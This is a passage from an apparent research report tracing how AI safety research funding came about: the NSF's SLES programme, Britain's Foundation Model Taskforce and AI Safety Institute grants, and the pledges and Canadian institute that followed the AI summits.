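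Murphy accepted that some of the money would be wasted, but thought the good research would be worth it. He suggested limiting the risk by asking NSF to fund only mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the individual parts of a neural network compute. Most alignment researchers seemed to agree that this was useful, and he thought such concrete work was less likely to go wrong. Another commenter cared less about the money than about the status that came with it, since an NSF grant marks a subject as legitimate to study.

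The campaign failed in its immediate aim, as NSF (2023) instead chose the topics of fair access to water, chemical sensors and designs inspired by nature. It is not known how many people sent in replies about AI safety, or whether NSF invited any of them to talk. AI safety may have been a poor fit, because NSF had asked for examples of results that could benefit society within three years, and the risks that most concerned the campaigners came from systems nobody had built yet.

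NSF announced these topics four days after it published the SLES call, so the two efforts are easy to confuse. Readers of Hendrycks's announcement wondered whether the new money came from the Accelerator, until one of them looked into it and concluded that it did not. Different NSF directorates ran the two programmes, and no source found links the campaign to SLES. The deadline for replies fell almost exactly a year before the SLES call, and Dori-Hacohen had hoped to influence programme managers even if the topic lost, but the managers who read the replies worked on the Accelerator. Hendrycks credited Open Philanthropy and did not mention any campaign.

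The episode still shows that people who cared about AI safety were seeking NSF's help in January 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Larks's complaint also suggests why a donor might have wanted to work with the agency. If money was plentiful and researchers were scarce, Open Philanthropy had little to gain from offering more grants to the same people. NSF could reach professors who had never heard of Open Philanthropy and give the subject some academic respectability. This is speculation, but it fits NSF's stated aim of creating a community of researchers.

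Larks was right about the scale. SLES was worth $10 million a year, or about 0.12% of the budget Larks had cited. The prediction about neighbouring fields was also fairly accurate, since the grantees had backgrounds in control theory and formal methods, though this doesn't settle whether their work was less useful.

### What ChatGPT could still have changed

NSF published the call almost three months after ChatGPT's release, so it had time to revise the text. The sentence most likely to have been added late is one that includes "foundational learning-based systems" with many later uses, since this plainly covers large language models. But researchers had been discussing such models since at least 2021, so NSF could just as well have written the sentence before the release.

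The budget calendar is enough to explain the date of the call, though ChatGPT might also have hurried it along. Heavy news coverage of AI could have led senior officials to quickly conclude a negotiation that had lasted most of a year. But NSF already planned to spend the first half of the money in fiscal year 2023, which ended on 30 September. The May deadline left about four months to review proposals and make awards. NSF normally allows itself six months just to give applicants an answer, so February was already rather late to issue the call.

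There is no sign that ChatGPT increased the planned budget. Public interest in AI or a good set of proposals could have contributed to the slightly larger first round of awards, but NSF did not explain the difference.

ChatGPT more plausibly influenced the applicants, who wrote their proposals between February and May 2023, when they could hardly have avoided hearing about chatbots. Of NSF's summaries of the 11 winning projects, one mentions ChatGPT. It describes a Harvard project on the theory of generative AI safety, which aims to give mathematical assurance that such systems will not stray from their intended behaviour. The Harvard team might have proposed similar work without ChatGPT, though perhaps under a different title. A second project, on "AI-based sequential generation", probably also concerns language models, which generate text one piece at a time. Most of the other projects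 were about robots, vehicles, power systems or general methods of machine learning.

The clearest change was in how NSF described the programme. When it announced the awards in October 2023, it said the programme covered "autonomous and generative AI technologies". Its February description had not used the term "generative AI", although generative AI had always been eligible and the rules had not changed.

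Universities did the same. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, introduced one of the University of Pennsylvania's awards by mentioning ChatGPT, two rival products and the risk of plagiarism. The project had little to do with any of these. Nikolai Matni and George Pappas planned to test their methods on a four-legged robot searching for people over rough ground in bad weather. They also wanted to find out which data are most useful for teaching a machine about safety. For example, a robot that slips on oil should learn more from the fall than from hours of walking on a flat floor. Someone who read only the article's first paragraph could reasonably have concluded that NSF set up the programme because of chatbots.

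Littman told FedScoop in a Q&A that NSF had been careful not to "swing the spotlight" towards language models and neglect other kinds of AI. He wanted researchers to find out how chatbots work and whether they can be made more reliable, but he doubted that the systems of the time could solve problems people had not already discussed.

### Missing records

NSF has not published its drafts of the call. A draft from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 would show which passages, if any, the agency added afterwards. Internal emails could show whether anyone cited the chatbot's success to argue for approving the programme or publishing the call sooner.

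The agreement between NSF and its donors is also not public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report* lists memoranda of understanding among the simple tools already available for partnerships between NSF and philanthropies, so the SLES partners may well have signed one. If they signed it before December 2022, ChatGPT could not have affected the terms they had settled by then. A later date would make its influence more plausible, particularly on the budget.

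Neither Open Philanthropy nor any of the four NSF officials named in the call has publicly explained how the talks began. Any of them could confirm or correct Hendrycks's "year". Anyone can request NSF's documents under the US Freedom of Information Act, but the law lets agencies withhold some records of internal deliberations.

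## How did ChatGPT and the extinction warnings redirect British money?

Unlike the NSF programme, British government money for AI safety clearly came after ChatGPT. In April 2023 the government gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce, mainly to help the country build and use AI. By mid-June ministers were presenting the same £100 million as money for safety research. The sum was worth about $127 million, more than six times the whole SLES budget.

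ChatGPT is a good explanation for why Britain had a Taskforce, but it explains the Taskforce's change of purpose less well, because the chatbot had been out for almost five months when the government published its original spending plan. Public warnings that AI might cause human extinction and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's conversations with the heads of the leading AI companies probably did more to change the purpose. Their effects are hard to separate because the company heads signed one of the warnings.

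### The original purpose

The British government first mentioned the Taskforce in March 2023, in an update to its foreign and defence policy. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a statement of government policy) published on 29 March, described the Taskforce's job as building British capability in foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and helping the country benefit from them. That description did not include safety research.

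Ministers mentioned existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, in a single clause of the white paper, as an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks that a new central team would monitor. They added that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk. They called alignment an important area of research and said the government would need to work closely with alignment researchers. They also thought it "premature" to take specific regulatory action on large language models.

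The UK government announced the money on 24 April. Its press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, said the Taskforce would spend it on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement". Ministers wanted "sovereign" capability, meaning that Britain would have its own AI for uses such as health care and teaching, and they expected the first public service pilots within six months. They also cited research suggesting that wide adoption of foundation models could triple national productivity growth.

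Safety was already part of this plan. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said that "the greatest capability we can develop is in the safety and reliability" of these systems. She valued safety because it would lead people and businesses to trust AI enough to adopt it. This is close to how engineers use the word, to mean dependability. Nobody quoted in the release mentioned extinction or loss of control.

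### The spring warnings

On the day of the white paper, newspapers were reporting an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The institute said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly. It argued that developers were racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that even their creators could not understand or reliably control.

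Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed the open letter, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stability AI head Emad Mostaque. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, signed the same day, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The total later passed 31,000.

The letter is best known for proposing a pause, which never happened. Its requests to policymakers also included "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". Britain came close to granting this within three months, but there is little sign that the letter was the reason. The letter came too late to affect the white paper, and ministers did not mention it when they announced the £100 million four weeks later.

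The second warning came from Ian Hogarth, who would soon run the Taskforce. He had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups and co-wrote an annual report on the state of the field. On 13 April the Financial Times published his essay, Hogarth (2023), *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He wrote that such an AI could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and might destroy the human race. According to Longreads' summary, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he wanted companies to cooperate, invest more in alignment research and accept some government oversight. The essay appeared 11 days before the government announced its plan for sovereign capability, so any influence it had on ministers was slow.

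Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google at the start of May fits the timing better. He left so that he could speak more openly about the dangers of AI. According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that intelligent machines might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not". He also said he was not sure there was a solution. Hinton was harder to dismiss than most critics because he had done much of the early work on neural networks and had just given up a job in the industry. But ministers did not name him in their main statements about the Taskforce, so the case for his influence depends on the date.

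### The Downing Street meeting

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement, published as the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), is the earliest of the government's texts to show the new policy. They had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", and the Taskforce would now "advance approaches to AI safety" that could inform other countries. Eight weeks earlier, existential risk had been one item on a list for officials to monitor. The Taskforce's old purpose remained, since the company heads also agreed to help it improve public services.

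TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the meeting, relying partly on two people with knowledge of it. After a polite discussion of what AI could do for the British economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to an AI safety summit Britain was planning for the autumn, and persuaded each of them to let the Taskforce test new models before release.

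The declaration in this account must be the extinction statement, because the pause letter did not mention pandemics or nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety only published the extinction statement on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it in advance, since the organisers had to collect signatures before publishing it. Or TIME's sources, speaking more than a year later, may have confused this meeting with a later conversation. The joint statement confirms that the group discussed existential risk on 24 May, but it does not mention a declaration or a summit.

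Other evidence suggests that the government was changing its mind before 30 May. On 26 May the Guardian reported that Sunak was considering tighter rules because the white paper was already out of date, according to CryptoSlate's *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak considering new rules to regulate AI*.

### The extinction statement

The one-sentence statement said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and classed this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio first among the signatories, followed by Altman and Hassabis. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatures, including Amodei's. The longer list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* includes Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu,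 and two leading Chinese scientists, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng.

Unlike the pause letter, the statement contained no specific request, which probably explains why the heads of three companies training larger models could sign it. Bengio and Mostaque signed both texts. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed, but none from Meta. The organisers hoped to bring extinction risk further into the "overton window", the range of ideas considered respectable in public debate.

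Sunak responded within hours, sharing the statement online and writing that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters he wanted people to be reassured, and said Britain could play a "leadership role" in regulating AI. A week later, Sanchez-Graells (2023) wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* that the recent warnings seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action.

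### June 2023

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, as he arrived in Washington to see President Biden. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* referred to the extinction statement, saying that "last week dozens of leading experts" had compared AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons. Sunak himself was more careful. He seemed to accept the comparison but said he wanted to avoid "scaremongering", according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023).

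The statement had not yet changed how the government described the money. In the same press release, the £100 million was still for a taskforce "to help build and adopt the next generation of safe AI", almost the same words as in April. The description changed five days later, in Sunak (2023), *PM London Tech Week speech*. According to UKTN (2023), Sunak said that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about risks up to "the most extreme", and that Britain would respond with "cutting edge safety research" funded through the Taskforce. He also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models.

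The government appointed Hogarth chair on 18 June. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers said safety research would be "a key focus" in the months before the summit. The Taskforce would study the risks of AI and help develop international safety standards. Hogarth said he had been asked to "supercharge" a field that had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". The funding was still £100 million, and ministers continued to speak of the "extraordinary opportunities" of AI, but they left out the April plan for infrastructure and procurement.

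Ministers may have chosen Hogarth because of his essay, but they also praised his commercial experience, and he would have been a natural candidate to run the Taskforce even under the April plan. His appointment did not start the turn towards safety, because Sunak had announced the new purpose six days earlier, though Hogarth may have advised the government privately before then.

### How much of the £100 million was for safety?

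On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, to acknowledge its role in assessing the most advanced systems, but it never entirely gave up the original purpose. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a statement by the minister Viscount Camrose on 19 September, shows that the Taskforce was still expected to strengthen British AI and find uses for it in the public sector. Camrose also once again described the £100 million as money to help Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI".

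Five weeks later, Sunak (2023), *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, described the whole £100 million as "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". The government finally divided the Taskforce's work in November, when it turned the Taskforce into AISI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explained that AISI would take over safety research and model testing, while the technology department would keep looking for public sector uses and building up British capability. Yet the same document repeated the claim that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country, citing the full £100 million.

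The government did not say in any of these texts how much money was for each purpose. Sunak's comparison may still have been true, because few other governments were spending much. But the £100 million was the budget of a body with several jobs, of which safety research became the most important.

### The reasons ministers gave

Donelan gave the clearest official statement that ChatGPT was a cause in her foreword to the November document. She called its release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" because people had been surprised by the rapid progress of a technology they had made themselves. AISI's mission was therefore to "minimise surprise".

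Her statement deserves some weight, but she was writing a year after ChatGPT's release and was not in office when the policy changed, because Chloe Smith was technology secretary in May and June while Donelan was on leave. The comparison also fits the first plan better than the second. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the United States responded mainly by trying to catch up. Britain's wish for sovereign AI in April 2023 was a similar response. The second plan, to test other people's models for dangers, was a different response and needs further explanation.

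In his speech of 26 October, Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full and argued that political leaders had a duty to act because so many of the main AI developers were giving the same warning. He presented the Taskforce and AISI as part of that action. He said that some experts thought such a disaster would never happen and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it, but that the consequences would be so serious that the government could not ignore the risk.

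This is the best direct evidence that the extinction statement influenced the funding. But Sunak was a week away from hosting a summit and had every incentive to present his policy as an answer to the world's leading scientists. His response on 30 May and the press release of 7 June are more convincing because they show him reacting to the statement at the time.

### Company influence

Some critics of the government argued that the companies had captured its policy. The companies did have good access. Besides the meeting in May, Smith held a round table with AI executives, and Hassabis appeared beside Sunak at London Tech Week. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* described Hassabis as a government adviser on AI as well as a signatory of the extinction statement. The press release announcing the summit quoted executives from five companies and no independent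 scientist.

The companies also stood to gain, because a government worried about future systems might pay less attention to the harms of existing ones, and voluntary testing was much less of a burden than new laws. In October Sunak said Britain would "not rush to regulate".

But in TIME's account of the May meeting, Sunak raised the risks himself, to the surprise of the company heads, so the account does not support the idea that they brought up the risks to steer him. The government then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, which are the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request after realising that they could do their tests through an ordinary chat interface. Officials decided that keeping the companies friendly was more important than confronting them. The companies therefore had a great deal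 of power over how the Taskforce worked, but this does not show that they had persuaded the government to create a safety programme.

### Effective altruists

A second explanation attributes the change to effective altruists. The best-known version is Laurie Clarke's article for Politico, *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* cites it in arguing that existential risk "took center stage" in 2023 and often drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing.

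Clarke found that three of the four organisations that partnered with the Taskforce in September had received money from donors linked to effective altruism. One, the Center for AI Safety, had organised the extinction statement and depended heavily on Open Philanthropy. Matt Clifford, who had advised Sunak on the Taskforce since April, spoke at an effective altruism conference in London in June and encouraged people who cared about AI safety to join the government. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic, though he agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models.

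The government denied that effective altruism had shaped its policy, and said Clifford was not a core member of the movement. A stronger objection is that most of the connections date from after the policy changed. The government chose the partners and Hogarth when it already wanted safety research, and in 2023 it would have struggled to find many experts on extreme AI risk with no links to effective altruism, because the movement's donors had funded much of the field. Clifford was involved early enough to have influenced the change, but he was also the adviser when the government published the April plan, which emphasised sovereign capability.

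Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk and an effective altruist whom Clarke interviewed, raised another objection. He said that groups like his had been lobbying the government for years, and he doubted that they had become any better at it. He thought that the world had changed instead. He seems to be right about the timing. The movement's main contribution was probably its earlier funding of the research and organisations that ministers turned to when they became worried. One of those organisations wrote the sentence that Sunak quoted.

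### Britain's place in the world

Sunak also wanted Britain to matter internationally. Before his trip to Washington, ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that he hoped for a global AI regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A few days later, Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported that he planned to tell technology leaders that Britain should be both the intellectual and the "geographical home" of AI regulation. The government argued that leaving the European Union let it act faster. It also had an economic motive. Sunak said in October that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment.

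This ambition was real, but ministers already had it in March, when they wrote in the white paper that they wanted to "lead the global conversation" on foundation models. In April they hoped that Britain would be a "global standard bearer for AI safety". Because they had the same ambition in March and June, it cannot by itself explain why the policy changed in between, but it helps explain the form of the change. Fear of AI alone might have led the government to pass a law, but its wish to lead gave it good reason to hold a summit and open the first institute of its kind.

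### Telling the causes apart

The later documents don't help much in choosing between these explanations. In a single speech in October, Sunak mentioned the extinction statement, the companies' cooperation, Britain's historic role and the prospect of new jobs, so the speech fits every explanation. The announcement of Hogarth's appointment does too.

The earlier documents are more helpful because each was written before some of the supposed causes. On 24 April the government knew about ChatGPT, could have read the pause letter and Hogarth's essay, and wanted to lead the world, but it still planned to spend the money on infrastructure and procurement. Either something after that date changed its plans, or the earlier warnings took some weeks to have an effect. By 24 May the government was discussing existential threats and had given the Taskforce a part in safety. The extinction statement was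 published only after that, so its publication cannot have started the change, though an advance copy might have contributed.

Hinton's departure, growing press coverage of the danger, and preparations for the Downing Street meeting all fell between those dates. No document shows which of them influenced Sunak most. The extinction statement then turned a private concern into a public commitment, and Sunak tied the £100 million to safety research only after it appeared. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) recalled that policymakers were "in a state of panic" when he announced the summit.

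The warnings alone were not enough. Every government could read the extinction statement, but by Sunak's account no other spent as much on safety. Britain differed in having a prime minister who took a personal interest and a large sum that was easy to redirect. The Taskforce reported directly to him, and at the end of April it had £100 million but no chair and no pilots under way.

ChatGPT probably helped to start the Taskforce, while the warnings and the meeting with the company heads changed its purpose. There is no sign that any of them increased its initial budget, which was £100 million in both April and June. The government did not promise more until November, when it said it would keep the Taskforce's funding at the 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided that AISI could show it still needed the money.

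## How did the AI summits lead to research grants?

A summit gives its host a deadline to announce something, and the host encourages its guests to make similar announcements. Any new bodies they create need staff, budgets and further meetings. This process can lead to research grants, though usually at a late stage.

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, credited the regular schedule of the AI summits with turning early discussions into "firm commitments". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, for example, governments persuaded companies to promise to present plans for managing risk at the next summit, in Paris. Velasco and colleagues knew the process well, since organisers of earlier summits had taken part in their workshop, but they also wanted the series to continue. Their list of its early achievements includes an international declaration, a scientific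 report and several national safety institutes, but no research grants.

### Bletchley

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Sunak had announced AISI a week earlier, on 26 October, as Donelan (2023) reminded a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. Sunak formally launched it on the summit's last day. The Taskforce already had its money and a research team by then, and the government used the summit to make the body permanent, with long-term funding.

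Gill (2023) wrote in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, an article for the London think tank the Institute for Government, that the government had arranged the summit quickly and could not count on concrete results. He thought the final package would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes" two weeks before the summit.

Other governments responded in different ways. The United States announced its own safety institute in the same week, which led some to debate whether it had upstaged its host. The Biden administration was publishing a long executive order on AI at the time, so it may have planned an institute anyway, but the timing suggests that officials also had the summit in mind. Singapore agreed to work with AISI on testing. Germany was more cautious, saying it was "interestedly taking notice" in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a UK government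 press release full of warm statements from other countries.

The first task of the AI Safety Institute (AISI) was to have tests ready for the powerful new models that ministers expected in 2024, and it was not set up to give out grants. In the founding document, the UK government said AISI would also pursue basic safety research, "convening external researchers" and supporting promising work that others had neglected. This allowed for grants, but ministers did not promise a funding call or set aside money for one. In early 2024, AISI was still mainly building its own laboratory. It said in a progress report that it had recruited 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

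The Bletchley summit did, however, lead to another deadline. Its participants decided to hold further summits every six months, starting in South Korea, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### Seoul

On 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit, Donelan announced up to £8.5 million (about $10.8 million) for research on systemic AI safety, roughly half the planned SLES budget. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* named two people to lead the programme. Shahar Avin was joining AISI on secondment from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, had joined a few months earlier to lead AISI's work on AI's effects on society.

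The call was not ready yet, and in guidance published the same day, *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), the UK government said it expected to make about 20 grants and would publish the applications "in due course". AISI opened the programme 146 days later, on 15 October, and by then it had dropped "fast" from the name. The general election and change of government in July probably explain some of the delay.

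This gap is good evidence that the summit affected the timing of the announcement. If AISI had finished preparing the call, researchers could have applied in May. Officials seem to have announced the money early so that Donelan could present it in Seoul. There is no sign that the summit made the grants themselves come any sooner.

The first phase was worth £4 million, enough for 20 projects of up to a year at the maximum grant of £200,000. AISI kept the other £4.5 million for later phases. It ran the competition with two parts of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which mostly funds universities, and Innovate UK, which funds businesses. In May ministers had also named the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, as a partner. It was not one of the organisations running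 the competition in October, and one of its teams won a grant.

The official entry for the call, the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* (2024), set out most of the following timetable.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2024 | Donelan announces the money in Seoul |
| 15 October | AISI opens the call, and UKRI starts looking for reviewers |
| 26 November | Applications close |
| 28 November – 5 December | Reviewers score the applications |
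| Mid-December | Applicants learn whether they are on the shortlist |
| Early January 2025 | An expert panel meets |
| 9 January | Deadline for detailed budgets from shortlisted applicants |
| Mid-January | AISI makes its final choice |
| 5 February | Grants start |

AISI ran the call quickly. Applicants had six weeks and needed a detailed budget only if they were shortlisted. Reviewers had one week, and UKRI's request for volunteers, *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024), estimated that the work would take each of them about three hours. AISI expected so many applications that it reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist at random. It received more than 300, and reviewers shortlisted 82, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. AISI funded 20, or less than 7% of applications.

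The planned start date was five days before the next summit opened in Paris. If AISI hoped to present winners there, it missed its chance, because it announced them after the summit, under the new name it adopted on 14 February, three days after the summit ended. The timing may have been a coincidence. The British government's financial year ends in March, which is another reason to start spending by February.

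### What the call invited

The AI Safety Institute asked researchers to look two to five years ahead. In *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), its answers to applicants' questions, it invited them to study where society was vulnerable to the most advanced AI, find the data needed to deal with those weaknesses, and test possible remedies. They could study almost any part of society, including schools, courts, hospitals, the media and the power supply.

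In one official example, a researcher working on model safety might try to stop an image generator from producing fake images. The AI Security Institute (AISI) was more interested in stopping them from spreading, for instance by changing the platforms where people share them. Similarly, AISI said its own staff tested how much a model could help a cyberattacker, while systemic research would examine how well essential services could withstand an attack and whether AI could help defend them. AISI was also interested in the risks that might emerge when AI agents from different developers interact.

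To see how this differs from SLES, suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' records. A SLES team might try to put a limit on how often the summaries leave out an allergy. A team with an AISI grant might ask whether doctors still read the full record, and what the hospital would do if the model went down for a day. The AISI team could do useful work without examining the model's internals, but it would need to know a lot about hospitals.

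The rules therefore allowed companies, charities and public bodies to lead projects, whereas NSF had limited SLES to universities and other non-profit organisations. Partners abroad could receive up to 30% of a grant. EPSRC and Innovate UK organised the reviews, but AISI made the final choice, so it had more control over who won than Open Philanthropy had over SLES.

AISI was fairly open about not yet knowing what to fund. It wanted to "crowdsource ideas" and find research groups it had "little awareness" of. One of its main tests of success for the first phase, worth £4 million, was whether the projects identified good subjects for larger grants from the remaining money.

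### Why AISI looked beyond the models

AISI's stated reason was that the danger from AI depends on where people use it as well as on the model. This is plausible, particularly because nobody can fully control the supply of models. A developer cannot take back a model it has published for anyone to download, and making one company's image generator refuse to produce fakes does little good if people can easily get another.

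Donelan presented the grants as the next stage of a plan. She said systems for evaluating models were "now in place", so "Phase 2" should be about making AI safe across society. Her description of the evaluations was generous, since AISI had published its first test results only that week.

There was probably a practical reason too. AISI depended on companies to let it test their unreleased models, and the companies had agreed to give access to the government, not to hundreds of academics. Outside researchers could much more easily study hospitals or social media.

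The summits may also have influenced the subject of the grants. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists four types of risk discussed at Bletchley: misuse, unexpected capabilities, loss of control, and harm from the spread of AI through society. Critics thought the government had paid too little attention to the last. In a speech in London on the first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked about an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm: "is that not existential for him?" Most of the civil society groups in London had not been invited to the summit and met at the British Library. The hosts of the Seoul summit then broadened the agenda to include innovation and inclusivity, and a programme on AI's effects on society suited that agenda well.

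However, no minister described the grants as an answer to the critics, and AISI already had its own reasons to study societal impacts. Its founding document had included them among the subjects for its early tests, and it had hired Summerfield to work on them months before Seoul. The criticism may still have made the subject more attractive to ministers.

### Trust and adoption

After Labour came to power in July 2024, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, kept the £8.5 million, the plan for about 20 grants, and the examples of deepfakes and cyberattacks. The main change was his justification for the programme.

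Kyle made his announcement in the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. He said his focus was on "speeding up the adoption of AI" to help the economy and public services, which required public trust, and that the research would make AI "safe and trustworthy at the point of delivery". AISI adopted the same argument, repeating the government's sentences on public confidence almost word for word in its own explanation of the programme.

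Kyle had changed the emphasis more than the argument. In May, Donelan had put protecting society first and productivity second. But she had told the Lords in November 2023 that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption", and had said much the same when she announced the Taskforce's funding in April 2023.

The argument works only if research on risks makes people more confident. Such research could easily do the opposite, for example by showing that hospitals are not ready to rely on AI. That finding would be valuable, but it would slow adoption. Neither minister discussed this possibility. Still, the argument was useful to anyone who wanted the programme to survive, because it gave a government mainly interested in growth a reason to pay for safety research.

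### The San Francisco pledges

The Seoul summit also led to a further meeting. Ten countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), declaring a "shared ambition" to form a network of institutes but promising no money. Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown* reports that Donelan called the agreement the "Bletchley effect" in action.

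The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. In its *Mission statement* (2024), members said they were "building on" the Seoul text. One of their priorities was synthetic content, meaning images, sound, video and text made by AI, which criminals can use for fraud or sexual abuse. In their *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content*, they listed research questions, partly to "incentivise research and funding".

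The US government announced that agencies and philanthropies had committed "more than $11 million" in response. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet on the meeting, lists the following pledges.

| Funder | Pledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| USAID, the US foreign aid agency | $3.8 million for one year | Safe AI in partner countries, including research on synthetic content |
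| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Scholarship on the network's questions |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years | Detecting synthetic content and reducing its risks |
| CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | $1.42 million a year | Identifying and reducing the risks |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI companies and philanthropies | $1 million | Safeguards for AI models and systems |
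| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | The network's questions |

These sums total about $11.3 million with only one year of the Korean money included, which is presumably how officials reached their figure. With all four years, the total is about $16.7 million. Governments supplied $7 million of the smaller total.

Not all of this was new money for research on synthetic content. USAID's pledge, the largest for a single year, was for a much wider programme, and the fact sheet does not show how much would go to that research. CSIRO "is investing" its money annually, which sounds like existing work. South Korea's pledge is better evidence that the meetings produced new funding. The country had announced its safety institute by the end of the Seoul summit, and six months later committed a specific sum to research through it.

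The claim that funders were responding to the research agenda is also slightly odd, because officials announced the agenda and the pledges together. The funders must have seen a draft or agreed to take part beforehand. Officials presumably collect pledges before a summit so that they can announce them together.

The pledges were not funding calls. The fact sheet listed no deadlines or application rules for researchers, and any grants would depend on what each funder did next.

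### Canada

Canada helped lead the San Francisco discussions of synthetic content but does not appear among the funders. It had launched its own safety institute eight days earlier.

Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, had announced the money for this institute on 7 April 2024. The C$50 million was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package, most of which was for computing power, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, described the announcement as one stop on a tour to promote the coming federal budget. Earlier stops were about housing and the cost of living.

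The Seoul summit was still six weeks away, so it cannot have prompted Canada's decision to create an institute. CSIS nevertheless treated the growing number of institutes, including Canada's, as one of Seoul's main outcomes. Bletchley is a more plausible influence. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing to help the minister answer questions in parliament, begins the institute's history with the declaration signed at Bletchley. Officials wrote the note a year after the summit and may have wanted to give the institute a distinguished origin. But Britain and the United States both announced institutes in the week or so around the Bletchley summit, and Canada copied the idea and the name in its next budget.

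The government launched the institute on 12 November, seven months after announcing the money. In the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), ministers mentioned that the network would meet later that month. CIFAR (2024), a research organisation that would run part of the programme, noted that the launch came "just days before" the meeting. The meeting probably influenced the launch date, since Canada could hardly have helped lead a meeting of safety institutes without having one.

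CIFAR received C$27 million of the C$50 million for research chosen by independent scientists. It issued its first call in early 2025, with a deadline of 27 February. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reported that projects would typically receive C$100,000 for up to a year. A separate competition for networks of researchers would offer up to C$700,000 over two or three years. CIFAR awarded the first ten grants in June 2025, according to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025).

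The programme's directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, decided to focus first on known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes and threats to privacy, rather than on the possibility that AI might destroy humanity. In choosing topics, they used the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley and Bengio chaired. The summit therefore had some influence on what Canadian researchers could propose, though it did not set the budget.

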